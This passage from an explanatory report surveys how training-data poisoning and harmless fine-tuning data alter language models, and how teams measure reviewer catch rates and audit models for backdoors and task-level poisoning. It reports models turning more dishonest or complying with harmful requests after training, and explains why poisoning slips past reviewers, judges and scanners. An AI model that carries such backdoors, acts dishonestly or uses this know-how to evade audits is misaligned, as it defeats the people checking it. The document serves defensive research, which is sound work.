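One early explanation was that a model's words are entangled, so that making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Later work found that the effect persists even when training leaves out the entangled numbers, and traced the signal to a few places in each list where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers.

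Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for how such small differences could add up to a preference for owls. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a set of values that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher, training on its lists no longer passed on the preference. Reversing the change in the student removed more than half of the effect.

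This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector directly to the model had no effect on its preferences, and no preference for any of those four passed to a student. The account would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models, since each model represents "owl" in its own way.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy evidence. Each number in a list is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so a single list provides very little information about the vector.

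To catch this, a reviewer would have to notice that thousands of lists differ slightly from those the same model would have written without the instruction. They would need a second set of lists for comparison, and the difference wouldn't show which trait the data carried. Blank and colleagues found that a model predicts the teacher's lists better with the right vector added. In principle, a developer with access to the model could use this to test for a trait, but they would need a good guess about which trait to look for.

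The problem extends beyond lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, an AI judge flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it how the poisoning worked. They didn't formally test human reviewers.

### Harmless data that weakens safety

Data can also make a model less safe when nobody intended any harm. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with discovering that models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The paper describes the same problem in models that process sound. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), the Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with harmful requests more often after training on code, on school mathematics, or on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

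Some ordinary material seems to do more damage than other ordinary material. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tended to be the most harmful. A reviewer couldn't reasonably reject a dataset for containing these. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters for explicit harm are little help either. It also mentions a possible cause of the damage, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response and is therefore easy to disturb.

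Training on harmless data often weakens a model's safety only slightly. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest for the datasets in earlier studies, but finds that it can be much larger under some conditions.

Training data can cause harm that nobody intended, as the business-skills data did when it made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Reviewers then have no signs of intent to find, such as a stranger with a new account or a change with no obvious purpose, and there is often no single example that anyone would call bad. A detection rate has no meaning for a dataset without bad examples. The closest equivalent in software is a useful new feature that slows down the rest of the program, which developers find by measuring the program's speed before and after the change. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic used what it learned from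 Opus 4.7 to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Where code-review rates apply

Code-review rates are a fair guide to how often reviewers will catch harmful training data when the harm is visible in a single example. Checking whether a response is wrong is much the same job as reviewing code, and it takes the same attention and knowledge. A reader without medical training may miss subtly wrong health advice for the same reason that some Zurich participants saw nothing wrong with MD5. The Zurich rates, 12% unprompted and 54% on request, are a sensible first guess at the chance that a reviewer will catch each such example.

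A developer can't infer from reviewers' detection rates whether removing the flagged examples will prevent the harm. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their bad-advice examples, about 300, misaligned a model roughly as much as all 5,900 did, although the researchers didn't mix in any good advice to dilute them.

If the harm is visible only across many examples, detection rates from code review overstate how often reviewers would catch it, because most of those rates come from flaws in one place. The closest match in code is a flaw that depends on distant parts of a program, and the Chromium OS results suggest that reviewers do badly on those, even though they can follow names from one part of the program to another, which reviewers of training data can't do. Results from auditing agents are a better starting point, because some of the agents' tests used data whose harm is spread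 across many examples.

Detection rates from code review don't apply to training data that shows no harm even when someone reads all of it, because they measure how often reviewers notice a visible problem. They mostly don't apply to harmless data that weakens a model's safety either, although the machine-learning researchers who predicted side effects slightly better than chance must have found faint clues in some of the datasets. A clean review of such data is hardly evidence that it is safe. The data's origin may be more informative, since subliminal learning usually needs a teacher model closely related to the student, and a developer can check that without reading any examples. This check wouldn't rule out every such attack, because researchers have reported some that work between unrelated models.

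## How can a team measure and raise its own catch rate?

A team can measure its catch rate by planting known bad examples and counting how many the reviewers flag. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their finds gives a rough minimum for how many bad examples they both missed. The best-tested ways to raise the rate are to tell reviewers exactly what to look for and to let them question the model before and after training. When the data contains nothing a reviewer could recognise as bad, recording where the data came from and limiting who can change it helps more.

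### Planting known bad examples

Many airports use threat image projection, a system that occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb or other threat to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the security officer spots it. Officers hardly ever see a real bomb, so without the added images nobody would know how often they miss one.

A developer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing known poisoned examples into a batch of training data and giving the batch to the reviewers as ordinary work. The developer must keep a list of the planted examples and remove every one before training.

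Suppose the reviewers catch all 60 planted examples. If their true miss rate is *m* and their misses are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *m* is 4.9%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. This upper limit is about 3/*n* after *n* items with no misses, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted examples without a miss.

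Most teams will miss some of the 60 examples. If reviewers catch 39, their measured catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 76%. This is precise enough to tell a good process from a poor one, but not to detect a small improvement.

The catch rate a team measures holds only for the kind of poison it planted. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer found 11 of 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts and related files, or 41%. It found 5 of the 6 errors in naming reporting standards but only 1 of the 9 breaches of style rules. A team that had planted only the naming errors would have measured a catch rate of 83%.

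Sixty examples with the same disguise are also a much weaker test than 60 with different ones, because a reviewer who recognises one will probably recognise the rest. If the team splits its 60 examples evenly among six kinds of poison and the reviewers catch all of them, the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind is still about 26%.

Airports have had trouble making the planted items realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the combined images look artificial, which could undermine the system. An officer who notices a badly inserted picture hasn't shown that they would notice a bomb. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned a laboratory test of this problem, described in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000). Officers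 would search for real threats as well as planted images, and the researchers would compare their hits and false alarms. A data team can run a simpler check by asking someone who knows nothing about the test to guess which examples the team planted.

Individual reviewers' scores need even more caution. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results before judging any one screener, and using a large stock of images representative of the items screeners are supposed to find. A reviewer who missed four of ten planted examples may simply have been given the hard ones.

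The team should run the test during normal work. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers when they knew they were being tested, so an announced test of data reviewers could overstate their catch rate. The team must also count false alarms on the ordinary examples.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planted examples can't show how much real poison is in a dataset. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. According to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*, the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992.

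Suppose one reviewer finds 20 poisoned examples, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that they catch about half of the poison. If their 15 finds are half, the total is 30. Together the two have found 25 different examples (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* examples and have *c* in common, the estimated total is

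*ab*/*c*.

The reviewers must work separately. Someone must also confirm each find before counting it, because false alarms that only one reviewer raised would make the total look too high.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the reviewers' misses are independent. If the dataset contained another 20 poisoned examples that neither reviewer could recognise, the three counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate would still be 30. The true total would be 50, and 25 poisoned examples would remain instead of 5.

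The estimate is too low even if some poison is merely harder for both reviewers to spot. In the earlier case, where half the poison is easy to spot and half is hard, each reviewer would find about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples. They would have 45 in common, which gives an estimated total of 80. Together they would have found 75, so they would expect 5 more when 25 remained.

Software inspections show how much this matters in practice. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues used records from eight inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Six to eight people had inspected each document, which had 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates of the defect count with the true totals.

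With two inspectors, the standard estimate was typically 45% too low. If the estimate of 30 poisoned examples above were also 45% too low, the real total would be about 55, with 30 still to find. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find did much better on average, although individual estimates still varied widely.

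Correcting the estimates upward has had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and they got better estimates by adding a correction based on experience. But when Briand and colleagues scaled up the estimates from two inspectors, the results were too scattered to use. The estimates were still too low for the documents with the worst underestimates and much too high for others.

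A rough estimate of the total number of defects can be good enough for deciding whether to repeat an inspection. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a team that repeats an inspection unless it has found at least 57% of the defects, the average for inspections in an earlier review. If the team finds 20 of 30 defects but estimates that there are only 24, it will think it found 83% instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the team is still right not to repeat the inspection.

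They simulated 48,000 two-person inspections and found that Chapman's formula gave the best decisions, better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which here gives 29.5 instead of 30. Unlike the basic formula, it also works when the reviewers have no finds in common.

*Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* supports this use with data on unplanted defects in requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they helped show when another inspection was needed.

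Nobody seems to have tested the method on poisoned training data. It often misses half of what remains, so a developer who needs to remove nearly all the poison can't rely on it and should treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak reassurance. Using two AI models as the reviewers would probably make the estimate less accurate, because their mistakes tend to coincide.

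### Measures that could raise the rate

The table shows which kinds of poisoning six measures address and what they cost.

| Measure | Poisoning it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the specific concern | Harm visible in a single example | Probably more false alarms |
| Withhold claims the reviewer can't check | Visible harm that comes with false reassurance | Loss of some true information |
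| Read across examples | Patterns spread over many examples, and rare poison in a large dataset | Computing time and more leads to follow up |
| Record where each example came from | Any kind, if the source arouses suspicion | Record-keeping for every example and change |
| Limit who can edit the data | Any kind, if the attacker has no permission to edit | Slower work for honest contributors |
| Test the model before and after training | Harmful behaviour that the tests can bring out, even if the data looks harmless | A training run, plus the tests |

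**Telling reviewers what to look for** is the method with the best evidence from human reviewers. Asking them to look for security problems multiplied the odds of detection about eightfold in the Zurich experiment, and pointing out a rarely checked type of bug had a large effect in Spadini and colleagues' experiment. Asking reviewers to "flag answers that recommend a product nobody asked about" is therefore likely to work better than asking them to "look out for poison". But Shahriar and colleagues' AI models mostly raised more false alarms when a prompt stressed the danger, so a team should use planted examples to check both its catch rate and its false alarm rate after any change to its instructions. Instructions also can't help if the data contains no sign of the problem that a reviewer could see.

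A team may raise its catch rate by withholding claims that reviewers can't easily check, such as that a contributor is an expert or that an earlier review found nothing wrong. The evidence for this comes mainly from AI reviewers of code. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false reassurance made several models miss more flaws, while true notes helped only slightly, so reviewers would lose little without such claims. A team may still need to know who supplied the data, but one person can use that information to decide how closely to check a batch while another reads the examples without it.

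**Reading across examples.** A summary of the whole dataset helped the auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* catch rare poison that it otherwise mostly missed. But such a summary still relies on some lines looking suspicious on their own, so it could easily miss the forty hotel recommendations if they were spread thinly over the dataset. Counting names would take less compute and would probably catch them more reliably.

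Researchers also look for patterns in a dataset by running it through the original model before training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. On datasets from four subject areas, the signals for dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness were stronger when the data was more wrong. These traits also changed the most in the models after training.

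This would let a developer flag a suspicious dataset without training a model on it. But the signal was stronger when the data was more false, and an expert reader can often recognise false statements too. It is less clear whether the method would work on data that contains no false statements.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also aims to predict unwanted behaviour before training, arguing that neither leading AI models nor people can effectively spot the signals in the data. That is too pessimistic as a general claim, since Ye and colleagues' best AI model predicted side effects fairly well. For now, the method in *From Data to Behavior* predicts the effect of a whole dataset but doesn't identify which examples to remove.

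### Records, permissions and official advice

Most attackers in the software cases bypassed reviewers by breaking into an account or taking over a project. Tighter control over who could make changes might have stopped them, but more careful review wouldn't have.

Official advice recommends both access controls and careful records. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They advise developers to:

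- check a dataset for malicious material before accepting it, as far as possible;
- log where the data came from in a record that people can add to but not alter;
- have each person who changes the data, including fine-tuning data, sign the change digitally;
- verify the database before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

A digital signature can show who approved an example and whether anybody has altered it since, but not whether the example is harmless. An employee with permission to edit the data could sign a poisoned example like any other. The nightly check that exposed the 2003 Linux backdoor was similar in that it only had to detect an unapproved change.

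Records of who supplied each example also help after a reviewer catches a poisoned one, because the team can then remove or recheck everything else from that source. A reviewer with a low detection rate can therefore be enough, since the team doesn't have to find every poisoned example by reading.

The agencies give no detection rates for any of these measures, and no experiment seems to have tested how much the measures reduce poisoning. The agencies warn that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers, and they call the filtering of bad training data "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest that companies provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. Detection and false positive rates from planted examples would be useful evidence.

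Later research casts doubt on one suggestion from NSA and its partners, which is to add harmless data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that this hardly weakened the backdoors they tested. Bowers and colleagues had more success with harmless examples that resembled the poison, but a team can add those only if it already knows roughly what the poison looks like.

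The agencies also tell operators that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely than a gradual one to mean an attack. That could help catch cruder attacks, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

AI companies have said less in public about how they review data, and none appears to have published a detection rate for its own reviewers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* cites 2025 documents from OpenAI and Microsoft on safety evaluations of customers' fine-tuned models. The researchers trained all eight of their harmful models through OpenAI's service, so the checks in place at the time didn't stop them. But they had chosen attacks that were hard to detect, so this is weak evidence of how often such checks catch cruder ones.

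### Testing the model before and after training

A test of the trained model is most informative when the tester has read the training data and can run the same test on the original model. In one audit from that experiment, a poisoned model gave harmful answers to 84% of test requests when the prompt included an instruction from its training data, and to 10% when the prompt included an ordinary instruction. The original model gave no harmful answers with either instruction.

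Testing only the trained model with the ordinary instruction would have shown a mildly unsafe model. Comparing it with the model before training shows that training caused the problem, and testing it with the instruction found in the data revealed how serious the problem was. But harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a small rise in harmful answers doesn't prove poisoning.

These tests can work even when the data looks harmless, which is an advantage over reading the data, however carefully. But the developer has already paid for the training run by the time the tests are run, and if they reveal a problem, someone still has to work out which examples caused it.

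### Auditing a model without its data

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may never see the training data. In *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested in detail what an auditor can do in this position. They audited 216 models with task-level poisoning, in which a model inserts certain content whenever it performs a particular task. For example, it might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short verse. There is no trigger phrase to find, because the task sets off the behaviour.

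The auditor needs the fine-tuned model, the original model and a list of tasks to test, and then:

1. gives both models the same text for each of 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each next word;
2. selects the three tasks on which the models differ most;
3. collects 90 responses from each model for each of those tasks;
4. reports poisoning if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task and in none of the original model's.

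The method detected the poisoning and named the right task for 56 of 108 models based on Llama (52%) and 61 of 108 based on Qwen (56%). These rates include many attacks that didn't work well. In 55 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of responses to the target task. Among the other 53, where the attack succeeded, the method named the right task for 45 (85%).

It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" had become common in that model's dialogue summaries. That is a false positive rate of 3.3%, but with so few models the true rate could be from nearly zero to about 17%. In a second set of 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on the run. At a 3.3% rate, a company that audited 1,000 models, 10 of them successfully poisoned, would catch eight or nine of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 33 clean ones.

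Testing more tasks can make the audit worse. When Sun and colleagues searched the responses for all 141 tasks instead of three, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. With so many tasks, a harmless phrase was almost certain to pass the 60% mark on at least one. The full search also took about 31 times as much computing time. Producing one model's 90 responses for a single task took 2.3 minutes on a data-centre chip, so the three-task version is fairly quick.

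The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the list omitted the poisoned task, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. It also did worse when the harmless training data covered many of the listed tasks. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, it identified the right task for 8 when the harmless data came from 20 tasks, but for no more than 2 when it came from 40 or 100. Selecting ten tasks for the second stage brought the number back to 8, but generating responses took 3.3 times as much compute. The method can also miss content that varies between responses or that the original model already produces.

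Access to the models' internal activity didn't help much. Comparing each model's internal activity with the original model's ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing next-word probabilities did so for 73. An auditor who can only query the two models is therefore at little disadvantage here, as long as the service reveals the probabilities of the most likely words.

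Other audits look for triggers. A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests whether recurring phrases change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

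Sun and colleagues ran this scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning, and it flagged none of them. It extracted pieces of the planted content from all 18, but the models had no trigger for it to reconstruct. Even among four models with ordinary triggers, it detected only two.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviours without assuming any particular kind of trigger or behaviour. They train a publicly available model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on a small set of harmless text. The imitation learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so a large difference between the two models on another prompt is a warning sign.

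They report that this reliably exposed hidden behaviour in their own and other developers' models, and that an attack designed to evade it succeeded only when it also removed that behaviour. However, the method requires access to the suspect model's internal activity and can score only the prompts the auditor thinks to try. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of poisoning to expect would have to run several of these methods and deal with the false alarms from each.
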